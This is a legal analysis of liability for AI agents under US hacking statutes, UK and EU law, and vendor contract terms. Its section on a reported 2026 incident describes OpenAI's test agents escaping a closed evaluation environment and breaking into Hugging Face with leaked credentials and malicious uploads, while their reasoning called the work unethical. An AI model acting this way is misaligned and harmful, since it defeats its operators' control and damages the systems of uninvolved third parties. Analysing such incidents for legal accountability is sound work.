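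California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), section 502 of the state's Penal Code, is broader than the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it also requires knowledge. It applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. It also covers taking data, introducing harmful code, and knowingly helping to provide a means of entry, and it has no $5,000 threshold for civil suits.

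### When a working password is not permission

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant, Nathan Van Buren, had searched a license-plate database for money. He was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because a person does that only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down inquiry," a person either may or may not enter an area of a computer, and a bad motive doesn't make permitted access unauthorized.

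An agent can hold a valid credential and still lack authorization, which depends on whom the system's owner has allowed in. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), former employees of a recruiting firm used a current employee's password to get into its database after the firm had canceled their own access. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that they had entered without authorization, even though the password worked and its holder had shared it. A password that an agent finds in a stray file is weaker evidence of permission than one a colleague handed over.

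In the PocketOS deletion, by contrast, access was permitted, because the token and the data both belonged to PocketOS and Railway let customers delete their own volumes.

The owner can also withdraw permission that a user has given. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media contacts in one place, and Facebook users gave it access to their accounts. Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter in December 2008 and blocked its IP address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses and continued. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that its access after the letter was unauthorized, despite the users' consent. The court compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can then keep that person out even though the friend consented. It added that breaking a website's terms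 of use is not enough by itself to violate the CFAA.

*Power Ventures* was an alarming precedent for companies that sell agents because it suggested that any large website could make an agent's access unauthorized by sending its maker a cease-and-desist letter.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sent such a letter to Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products would not be authorized in the Amazon store, and Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. Amazon gives a harsher account, reported in Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, in which the companies agreed in 2024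 to pause agentic shopping and Perplexity later brought it back disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) identifies the provisions it sued under as section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA and the CDAFA's rule on knowing access. Amazon said it was worried about the security of password-protected accounts. Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* recounts Perplexity's reply that Amazon was really worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements.

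On March 9, 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a lawsuit is pending. She found that Amazon would probably win because Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, a finding that applied *Power Ventures* to an agent. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17 that the Ninth Circuit had put it on hold until the appeal was over.

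The appeal depended on how the Assistant works. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which analyze them and return instructions on where to go next. The browser on the user's own computer follows those instructions. All messages to Amazon come from that browser, not from Perplexity's servers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs both the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions.

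On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion starts with the text of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. That word means a person or a company. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," the court wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so someone else must have accessed Amazon. Because the user's browser had sent the requests, the court held that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help and that Perplexity had not. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether Amazon's refusal of permission counted.

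The judges reasoned that their own precedent, *Power Ventures*, was mostly about permission and had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers. They found a closer match in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a trial court refused to hold a company liable for a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's machine. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but neither software company's servers communicated with the website's servers.

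The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. It worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI browser. That is a good reason for caution, but under the holding the user is the one who accesses the website, so the ruling doesn't obviously make users safer. In comments printed with McCarthy's post, Goldman asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's customers and whether Amazon could now sue them instead. The customers' best protection is probably the older rule that breaking a website's terms isn't hacking.

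The California claim failed for the same reason, but the reasoning is less convincing here. The CDAFA covers someone who *causes* a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes instructing a computer or causing input to it. Perplexity's servers send the browser step-by-step instructions for what to do on Amazon's site. The court replied, as McCarthy quotes it, that the inquiry still focuses on "the person accessing or causing the access," but it didn't explain why Perplexity had not caused the access.

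"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the court wrote, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including in tort. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray point out that claims based on such terms can be valuable. LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop the data company hiQ from copying public profiles, but later won $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction for breach of contract.

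Digital-rights groups welcomed the decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's reading, called it the right conclusion "as both a legal and technical matter" on its website. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation.

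On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which potentially destructive agents may enter, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The August ruling therefore stood, and the lawsuit returned to the trial court with the rest of Amazon's case undecided.

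The ruling's main weakness is that it makes liability depend on where the software runs. Many coding agents run on the toolmaker's computers, not the user's. Such an agent might perform the same task for the same user, but the toolmaker's servers would access the other websites. Ropes & Gray warn developers that this design may lead to a different result. A toolmaker could respond by moving the final step onto the user's machine, which would change its legal position without making anyone safer.

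Goldman expects courts to examine ever more closely what each software company does to help its users, until a company crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line" and becomes the one who accesses. He mentions Ticketmaster's 2007 lawsuit against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats. As he understands the facts, RMG's customers pressed the buttons too, but RMG still lost.

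### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Perplexity knew where its agent was going, so the dispute was over who had gained access. In July 2026, by contrast, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to go there.

OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed test environment, but they left it, reached the internet and looked for a solution to their assigned problem at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the activity from July 9 to July 13 and reports about 17,600 actions and effects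 on other services.

The agents used leaked credentials and uploaded malicious files, and in under thirteen hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator control across several clusters of servers. They reached confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems, and a small set of source-code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents obtained permission to change code but that Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in any software it released, a distinction that matters for damages.

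OpenAI says its security team noticed the models' unusual activity, Hugging Face's team detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, and the two then got in touch (summarized in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*). Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* emphasizes instead that OpenAI lost control of its models and didn't notice for several days. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible. Law enforcement also became involved.

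Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and hire outside investigators, which must have cost more than $5,000 almost immediately. But it has shown little interest in suing. Instead, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for $100 million, partly in computing power for building defenses, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The article notes that how much OpenAI owes depends on what happened. The models may have escaped on their own, which would be a new problem for the whole industry, or an engineer may have set up the test environment badly, which would be one company's mistake. For the purposes of the CFAA, neither explanation describes anyone entering Hugging Face's systems on purpose.

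### A lawsuit from a bystander

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has not gone to court, but the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the law firm Gerstein Harrow sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. The complaint, described most fully in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), alleges that OpenAI violated the CDAFA by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing them to be accessed, without permission, by taking data from them, and by introducing harmful code. It puts the number of agents involved at about 700.

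The CDAFA lets the owner of a computer sue, but LASST owns none of the computers involved. It therefore brought its claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party challenge a business practice that violates some other law. The plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public on the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organization can meet this requirement by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it doesn't spend that time on the lawsuit itself. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under this law, and LASST is asking for court orders and attorneys' fees. One order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, directly or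 through its agents.

LASST founder Tyler Whitmer wants the law to connect harm caused by an agent to "a responsible human" or company (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the breach a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit."

### Can a malfunction be an intentional entry?

If an agent is a tool, then its operator is the one who accesses the computer. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning on this point helped Perplexity, but it works against OpenAI, which ran its agents itself, for its own purposes, with no customer in between. So if any person or company accessed Hugging Face's computers, it was OpenAI. The CDAFA's phrase "causes to be accessed" makes this argument even easier. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko takes roughly this view in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face*, saying that a company that uses an AI model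 for security testing is fully liable if something goes wrong, and that "AI did it" is no excuse.

Operating a tool may well be enough to make someone liable in general, but the hacking statutes require more. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they* goes through the CFAA's requirements under the heading "It looks exactly like a crime," and most of them fit. OpenAI's agents gained access without permission and obtained information. The difficult requirement is that the defendant acted on purpose. The law doesn't treat tools as having intent, so a court has to find it in a person, and a person whose tool malfunctions didn't intend the malfunction.

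In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-directed program that copied itself from one computer to another over the early internet. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, but it copied itself faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Morris argued that the government had to prove he meant to do damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his conviction because the statute required intent only for the unauthorized access.

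*Morris* shows that a person who sends out an agent to break into whatever it can find intends those entries, even without choosing each target. A Railway engineer who deliberately points agents at a competitor's platform is much closer to Morris than to an unlucky user. But Morris built his program to get into other people's computers, and that part worked as planned. OpenAI's test was supposed to stay inside a closed environment, so the entry was a malfunction.

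LASST's complaint cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which says that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical." Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking." If the agents are tools and not people, these statements can't supply the knowledge that the statute requires of a person, even though they sound like evidence of a guilty mind. LASST can't easily treat the agents as instruments when arguing access and as knowing participants when arguing intent. Their reasoning would be powerful evidence if an OpenAI employee read it during the intrusion and let the intrusion continue.

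Nor does California's ban on blaming the AI, section 1714.46, clearly solve the problem. LASST could say that "we didn't know what our agents were doing" is the barred defense in different words. But knowledge is part of what the plaintiff has to prove. If OpenAI said nothing at all, LASST would still need evidence that someone there knew. The section removes an excuse, and it doesn't make an agent's acts knowing or intentional. California's legislature can write a rule that transfers responsibility when it wants to: in civil suits under the CDAFA, the conduct of a child counts as that of the parent. No comparable rule covers software. (The section also speaks of AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff," and LASST's own harm is some redirected staff time.)

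LASST's better argument is that OpenAI had warnings. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the suit's claim that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. According to the complaint, agents had reached the internet by May 26 and seized control of an internal OpenAI system on June 26. OpenAI took that system offline on July 5 and resumed the evaluations on July 7, two days before the activity at Hugging Face began. It had run the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. LASST alleges that employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness."

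*Willful blindness* is a legal substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that it requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A defendant who merely knows of a serious risk and ignores it is reckless, and one who should have known is negligent. A California court need not follow that test when it interprets the CDAFA, but it would still have to distinguish willful blindness from recklessness and negligence in some similar way.

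On the facts alleged, recklessness looks easy to argue, but knowledge is harder. By July 7, people at OpenAI apparently knew that these agents could get out. LASST would have to show that they also knew, or avoided finding out, that the agents would enter computers belonging to someone else. Evidence that staff had seen agents probing outside systems in June would help a great deal. Evidence that OpenAI missed the intrusion for several days would weaken LASST's case, because it suggests that OpenAI didn't know what the agents were doing. Uncomfortably, a statute that requires knowledge tends to favor a company with poor monitoring, unless the company kept itself ignorant on purpose.

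Knowing that some harm will occur is also different from knowing that a particular event will. A carmaker knows with near certainty that some of its cars will kill people next year, and no court treats those deaths as intentional. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law therefore suggests treating certainty as intent only where the defendant can foresee harm to a particular victim or a small group. A toolmaker with a million customers may be certain that some agent will misuse a credential this month. That alone won't make it a hacker, even though Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible incidents of agents behaving problematically.

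A specific warning is much stronger evidence of knowledge. If Hugging Face had written to OpenAI on July 10 that its agents were inside, and OpenAI had left them running, the rest of the intrusion would have been knowing by any definition. Amazon's letter gave Perplexity such a warning in their dispute, where nobody could claim that the Assistant had accessed the store by accident. A victim who discovers an agent in its systems should therefore tell the operator in writing at once.

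In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for access without authorization unless the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorized. The same policy protects good-faith security research. OpenAI was doing security research, but on its own models, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

The CFAA requires intent for a sound reason. A violation can send someone to prison, and few people would want to jail a user because a program misbehaved. The case for making the operator compensate victims, however, doesn't depend on intent. Hugging Face's bill for investigators is the same whether OpenAI meant to break in or was careless. But the same words in the CFAA govern both civil claims and criminal charges, so a court can't relax the intent requirement for victims without also relaxing it for prosecutors.

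### Who is liable in ENTRY?

The company in ENTRY gave no permission, and under *Nosal*, the fact that the agent found a working credential doesn't change that. If the agent ran on the user's computer, *Amazon v. Perplexity* suggests that the user, not the toolmaker, accessed the server. But the user thought the agent was fetching a report from somewhere it was allowed to go. The user therefore didn't make an intentional entry under the CFAA or a knowing one under the CDAFA, and the company's claim against the user should fail.

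Small changes would reverse this. Suppose the agent stops and asks, "I found a login for another company's server. Use it?" A user who reads this and clicks yes has entered the server on purpose, but one who clicks yes without reading, as people do after seeing many such messages, has been careless, and a court would probably not call that intentional. The toolmaker's log would show the click in both cases, and the user would have a hard time proving they hadn't read the message.

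Now suppose the agent runs on the toolmaker's servers and contacts the company from there. The toolmaker becomes a much more plausible candidate for the one who accessed the company's systems, but it knew even less than the user about this particular task. The company might turn to the CDAFA's rule against knowingly helping to provide a means of access. That rule would fit a toolmaker that advertised its agent's ability to get past logins, but not one that sells a general-purpose assistant with a weak check on credentials. Calling the weak check a design flaw would weaken the company's case under federal law, because section 1030(g) bars that kind of claim.

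So if an uninvited program copies a company's files, the company probably can't recover damages under either hacking statute, even though everyone agrees that the program shouldn't have been there. It would have a better chance suing for negligence, which doesn't depend on what anyone knew or intended.

These laws barely apply to PURCHASE and DELETION. The seller in PURCHASE welcomed the order, and the consumer had let the agent use the account. The firm in DELETION had allowed the agent onto its computers. The firm could argue that the toolmaker caused damage without authorization by sending a faulty program, but section 1030(a)(5)(A) requires that the toolmaker intended the damage.

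### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

British law produces a similar result by different means. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows that at the time. This wording suits agents fairly well because a person who starts one causes a computer to perform a function, so nobody has to argue over whether the user or the software did the accessing. The person also need not intend to access any particular computer or data, so the offense covers someone who releases an agent to get into whatever it can.

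The Act does not require malice. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant. He had donated to a tsunami appeal online, grown suspicious of the website and tested whether he could reach parts of it that were closed to him. He meant no harm, but he knew what he was doing. The user in ENTRY did not, and so commits no offense under section 1.

Section 3 covers unauthorized acts that impair a computer, hinder access to data or make data unreliable. Parliament included recklessness here, so a person is guilty if they intend such an effect or are reckless about whether it will happen. In English criminal law, being reckless means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. That might seem to describe an operator who releases a badly tested agent onto the internet.

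Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act usually won't cover someone who is merely careless in setting up an agent. Recklessness about the effect of an act is enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorized. Suppose a consultant points an agent at a supplier's server, knowing that the supplier hasn't agreed and accepting the risk that the server might crash. If it does crash, section 3 applies, even if the consultant hoped to avoid that. But if a client hires the consultant to test the client's own server and the agent strays into the supplier's by mistake, the consultant is not guilty, however sloppy the setup, because they didn't know of any unauthorized act. The CFAA similarly requires intentional unauthorized access for its offense of recklessly causing damage.

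Section 3 is also hard to apply in ENTRY because the agent copied the files without impairing them or the server. If it had deleted the originals or overloaded the server, a prosecutor could show impairment but would still lack a person who knew the act was unauthorised.

The 1990 Act also gives victims no right to sue. A criminal court can order a defendant to pay compensation only after convicting them. A British company in Hugging Face's position would have to sue for negligence, breach of confidence or breach of contract.

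The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems likewise requires countries to punish unauthorized access only when somebody commits it intentionally. Under the directive, a company can also be liable when poor supervision by its managers allowed someone under its authority to commit such an offense for the company's benefit. This rule doesn't cover the actions of an agent that escaped from a test environment, because the offense must be committed by a person.

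## Disclaimers, liability caps and indemnities in vendors' terms

If a court treats the firm's loss in DELETION as purely economic, the firm can recover only under its contract with the toolmaker. Such contracts usually make the user responsible for what the agent does and limit the toolmaker's liability to a few hundred dollars. Some also require the user to pay if somebody else sues the toolmaker. Courts refuse to enforce some of these terms, more often against consumers than against businesses and more often in Europe than in the United States.

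### What users agree to

OpenAI calls its autonomous agents "dots". Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, users are responsible for the actions dots take on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also give clear instructions, set limits and review what the dots do. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online terms, dates these duties to September 30.

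The US version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the user responsible for "all Actions", which covers anything the software does for the user. The user also acknowledges that actions may not "be error free or operate as you intended".

One clause in Cursor's *Terms of Service* is narrower. It concerns a feature that runs code without confirmation, and a user who enables that feature assumes all the risks of the code. The firm in DELETION did the opposite and left confirmation on, so the clause shouldn't apply to a bug that made the agent behave as if the feature were enabled. But Cursor has a broader clause too. As Schneider noted in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (2025), it also puts on users all the risks of using the model's suggestions. (The company's website now carries the title "Cursor is now Grok Build".)

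Some vendors don't expressly deny being the user's legal agent. Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI providers' terms, found that xAI's consumer terms of April 2026 forbid "taking unauthorized actions on behalf of others" but contain no such denial. The omission gives consumers a little more room to argue that a company whose software shops for them is their legal agent.

Hosting companies have started to write such clauses too. The cloud platform Vercel announced in *Updates to legal terms* that its terms now address actions AI takes on a customer's account, including AI from another company. A customer whose agent deletes hosted data may therefore find that both the agent vendor's contract and the host's limit its claims.

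The clauses that limit compensation usually come later, often in capitals. An *"as is" clause* removes the promises about quality that the law would otherwise add to a sale. An *exclusion of consequential damages* rules out compensation for knock-on losses such as lost profits. A *liability cap* sets a maximum on any compensation still owed. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses, such as the toolmaker's costs when a third party sues it. An *arbitration clause* sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court, usually with a ban on group claims.

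OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover American consumers, provide the service "as is" and exclude damages for lost data. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also exclude damages for lost data for business customers. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement does promise businesses that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. ConductAtlas' *Perplexity AI Terms of Service* reports that Perplexity's terms include a liability cap and an arbitration clause, but a model wrote that summary and no person checked it.

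| Supplier and US customers | Date of terms | Most the supplier pays | Claims the customer must cover | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | January 2026 | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is more | None, unless the customer is a business | Arbitration, with 30 days to opt out |
| OpenAI, businesses | May 2025 | Twelve months' fees, with no cap for gross negligence or willful misconduct | Claims over prohibited uses, the customer's content or its own applications | Arbitration |
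| Anthropic, consumers | October 2025 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Any claim related to use of the service or its actions | San Francisco courts |
| Anthropic, businesses | June 2025 | Twelve months' fees | Claims over the customer's data or prohibited uses | Arbitration in San Francisco |
| Perplexity, consumers | 2026 | Six months' payments or $100 | A broad range of claims | Arbitration |

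The date for Anthropic's business terms comes from ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. OpenAI's newer business terms are dated January 1, 2026, and according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, they keep the twelve-month liability cap and arbitration. Microsoft's general consumer agreement has long capped liability much lower, at one month's fee, or $10 for a free service.

Cursor, by contrast, recently moved away from arbitration. Since August 13, 2026, its users have had to sue in Wichita or Tarrant County, Texas, under Texas law, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026). A court case is public and, unlike arbitration, can set a precedent. But a customer in Oregon with a $3,000 claim may find suing in Texas no more useful than arbitration.

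Companies often release new agent features as "beta" versions, for which customers have even fewer rights. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to business customers for beta services to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is *less*. A company that spends $500,000 a year could therefore recover at most $1,000. Cursor's general terms and its *Master Services Agreement* with businesses both exclude all liability for beta services. OpenAI's business agreement also excludes it, so OpenAI's promise about documentation gives customers little protection when they use beta services.

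### A $240 limit on a $75,000 loss

Suppose the firm in DELETION has paid $20 a month for a year, on terms that cap the vendor's liability at the last twelve months' fees. It can recover at most $240, or 0.32% of the $75,000 it lost. If each of its ten employees had a $20 plan, the cap would rise to $2,400.

The firm might not receive even $240, because the cap applies only to losses that the contract doesn't exclude. If the terms exclude lost data and lost profits, they rule out most of the $75,000 before the cap applies. The remaining loss is roughly the difference in value between an agent that asks for confirmation and one that doesn't, which could amount to a partial refund.

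A small firm can also end up with consumer terms without noticing. Anthropic's commercial terms don't cover its Claude Pro subscription, even when an organization uses it. A firm that buys individual subscriptions to save money may therefore be subject to the six-month cap ($120 on a $20 monthly plan) and the broader indemnity.

In PURCHASE, a consumer who has subscribed for a year at $20 a month could recover up to $240 of the $900 under OpenAI's terms and $120 under Anthropic's. Someone in their first month could recover up to $100 under either. OpenAI's arbitration clause lets individuals use small claims court instead, which is much more practical for a dispute over a plane ticket.

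### When American courts refuse to enforce a limit

A term binds a user only if the user agreed to it. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause because the website mentioned its terms in tiny gray type near a "continue" button. The court required reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and a clear act of agreement. Vendors that require customers to tick a box next to a visible link to the terms usually meet this test.

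Disclaimers also have to be easy to see under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on commerce that nearly every state has adopted. Article 2 of the UCC, on sales of goods, includes an implied promise that a product is fit for its ordinary purposes, and a written disclaimer of that promise must be conspicuous. Anthropic tells its American users, "We are using ALL CAPS to explain this", and a court would probably find that conspicuous. But in a 2002 bankruptcy decision, *In re Bassett*, the Ninth Circuit called lawyers "deluded" if they think capitals automatically make text conspicuous. Massachusetts and Maryland don't let sellers of consumer goods disclaim the implied promise at all.

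The toolmaker specifically promised a confirmation step, which gives the firm a better argument than the disclaimer's small print does. Under Article 2, a factual promise about a product that forms part of the bargain is an *express warranty*. A general disclaimer doesn't cancel an express warranty if the two can't reasonably be read as consistent. A promise that the agent will ask before deleting anything is hard to reconcile with a term saying the agent is sold with no promises.

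If a customer relies on a promise in an advertisement or manual, the toolmaker would argue that it was never part of the contract. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, include an "entire agreement" clause, which a company can use to keep such statements out of a lawsuit. In its business terms, however, OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation, so it breaks the contract if the documentation describes a confirmation step that fails to appear. The liability cap would still limit the damages the customer could recover.

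It is uncertain whether Article 2 applies to an agent. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit treated software on a disk as goods, and some courts have treated downloads the same way. A subscription to a program on the toolmaker's servers looks more like a service, so a court might apply judge-made contract law instead. The choice has a limited effect, because courts sometimes borrow Article 2's rules for other contracts, and the rules against unconscionable terms and gross negligence apply either way.

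Article 2 also lets a buyer escape a limited remedy that *fails of its essential purpose*. The usual example is a seller who promises only to repair a product and then can't. In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), the Ninth Circuit set aside both the limited remedy and the exclusion of consequential damages after a supplier never managed to fix the bugs in its software for medical laboratories. Five years earlier, in *Chatlos Systems v. NCR*, the Third Circuit had enforced a similar exclusion even though the seller hadn't got the buyer's computer system working. The firm in DELETION would struggle with this argument in either court, since a toolmaker can always pay $240. Anthropic's business terms state that the limits apply even if a remedy fails in this way.

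*Unconscionability* is a more promising argument. A court can refuse to enforce a term if one side had no real choice about it and the term is unreasonably harsh. Judges use this power sparingly for businesses, and Article 2 treats limits on commercial losses more leniently than limits on compensation for injured consumers. But in *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a California appeals court refused to enforce a disclaimer and an exclusion of consequential damages against a farming company whose tomato-sorting machine couldn't keep up with the harvest. The company had had no real opportunity to bargain, and the manufacturer was better able to prevent the loss.

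Many states also refuse to let a company limit its liability for *gross negligence*, an extreme departure from reasonable care. In the New York case *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a safeguard failed much as the confirmation step did. A dispatcher for the company monitoring a Manhattan skyscraper's fire alarms misunderstood a phone call and then ignored signals of a real fire. New York's highest court held that neither a full exclusion of liability nor a token cap would protect the company if a jury found gross negligence.

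California, whose law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's US terms, has a similar rule against releases of liability for future gross negligence. Its Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a company also can't cap damages for willful injury, though the ruling doesn't apply to an ordinary breach of contract.

An ordinary bug isn't gross negligence. A customer has a stronger argument for gross negligence if the toolmaker knew that its confirmation step was failing, kept advertising it and warned nobody. Staff replies such as those in the Cursor forum, where employees acknowledged repeated failures of Plan Mode, could therefore help a customer recover far more than the $240 cap. The customer would still have to prove that the company's response was extremely careless and not just slow.

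### Consumers have stronger rights in Europe

OpenAI offers much better terms to European consumers than to American consumers. Its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Switzerland and the UK, commit it to reasonable skill and care, make it responsible for losses caused by its own breach, and set no cap on its liability to consumers. For business use, an addendum restores the cap and indemnity from the American terms. The European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) doesn't require users to indemnify Anthropic and lets consumers sue in their home country, but it still caps liability at the greater of six months' fees or €100.

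A European court might not enforce that cap. Under Directive 93/13 on unfair contract terms, a term that a consumer had no chance to negotiate isn't binding if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. The directive's list of suspect terms includes inappropriate limits on a consumer's rights when a supplier performs badly. After the EU Court of Justice's decision in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), a judge generally has to strike out an unfair €100 cap and apply the ordinary law, and can't replace it with a fair cap of, say, €5,000.

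Directive 2019/770 adds rules for digital content and services. These must have the features and security that a consumer can reasonably expect, given the supplier's public statements. A supplier can offer less only if it specifically tells the consumer about the difference and the consumer separately accepts it. A general warning in the terms that actions may go wrong isn't enough. If the product falls short, the consumer can demand a repair, then a price reduction or cancellation, and the supplier can't exclude these rights by contract.

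However, the directive leaves compensation for other losses to national law. The father in Budapest whose agent erased his family photographs could get some of his subscription fee back under the directive. He would have to seek compensation for the photographs under Hungarian contract law or through a product liability claim, which the supplier's terms can't exclude.

People may not know they have these rights. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's perspective and raised new concerns about responsibility and liability. Users must accept such terms before using a service, but earlier research shows that people don't understand them well.

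In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives the father a claim that he probably wouldn't have under the country's product liability statute. Under section 46, a trader whose digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content must repair the damage or pay compensation if reasonable care would have prevented it. The father's photographs are digital content, and careful testing should find a bug that skips a confirmation step. A toolmaker could argue that an agent running on the toolmaker's own servers is a service and not digital content, but the Act also requires traders to provide services with reasonable care.

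A trader can't exclude the father's section 46 claim unless the exclusion is fair, and an English judge may read such terms strictly. In *Green v Petfre* (2021), a gambler won about £1.7 million in an online blackjack game, and the bookmaker Betfred refused to pay because the software had a fault. The High Court held that Betfred's exclusion clauses didn't cover what had happened and weren't clear or fair enough to bind him anyway.

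British businesses have to rely on the older Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Under the Act, a company that uses standard terms can limit its liability for breach of contract only if it proves that the limit is reasonable. Courts consider bargaining power and, for a money cap, the supplier's resources and access to insurance. In *St Albans v ICL*, the dispute over faulty tax software, the courts rejected a £100,000 cap when the trial judge had put the loss at about £1.3 million. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal enforced a limit equal to the price paid because both sides were experienced businesses that had negotiated over the terms.

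A $240 cap imposed on a ten-person firm is much closer to the first case. But the firm may not be able to make this argument, because the 1977 Act generally controls these terms only if the law of some part of the UK governs the contract, or if the supplier chose foreign law mainly to avoid the Act. Anthropic's commercial terms specify Irish law for British customers, and OpenAI's business-use addendum specifies California law.

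### How a third party's claim comes back to the user

The customer who lost $25,000 in DELETION never agreed to the toolmaker's terms. A contract generally can't take away the rights of someone who isn't a party to it, so the toolmaker can't use its disclaimer or cap against this customer. If the customer can establish negligence or strict liability, it can claim the full $25,000.

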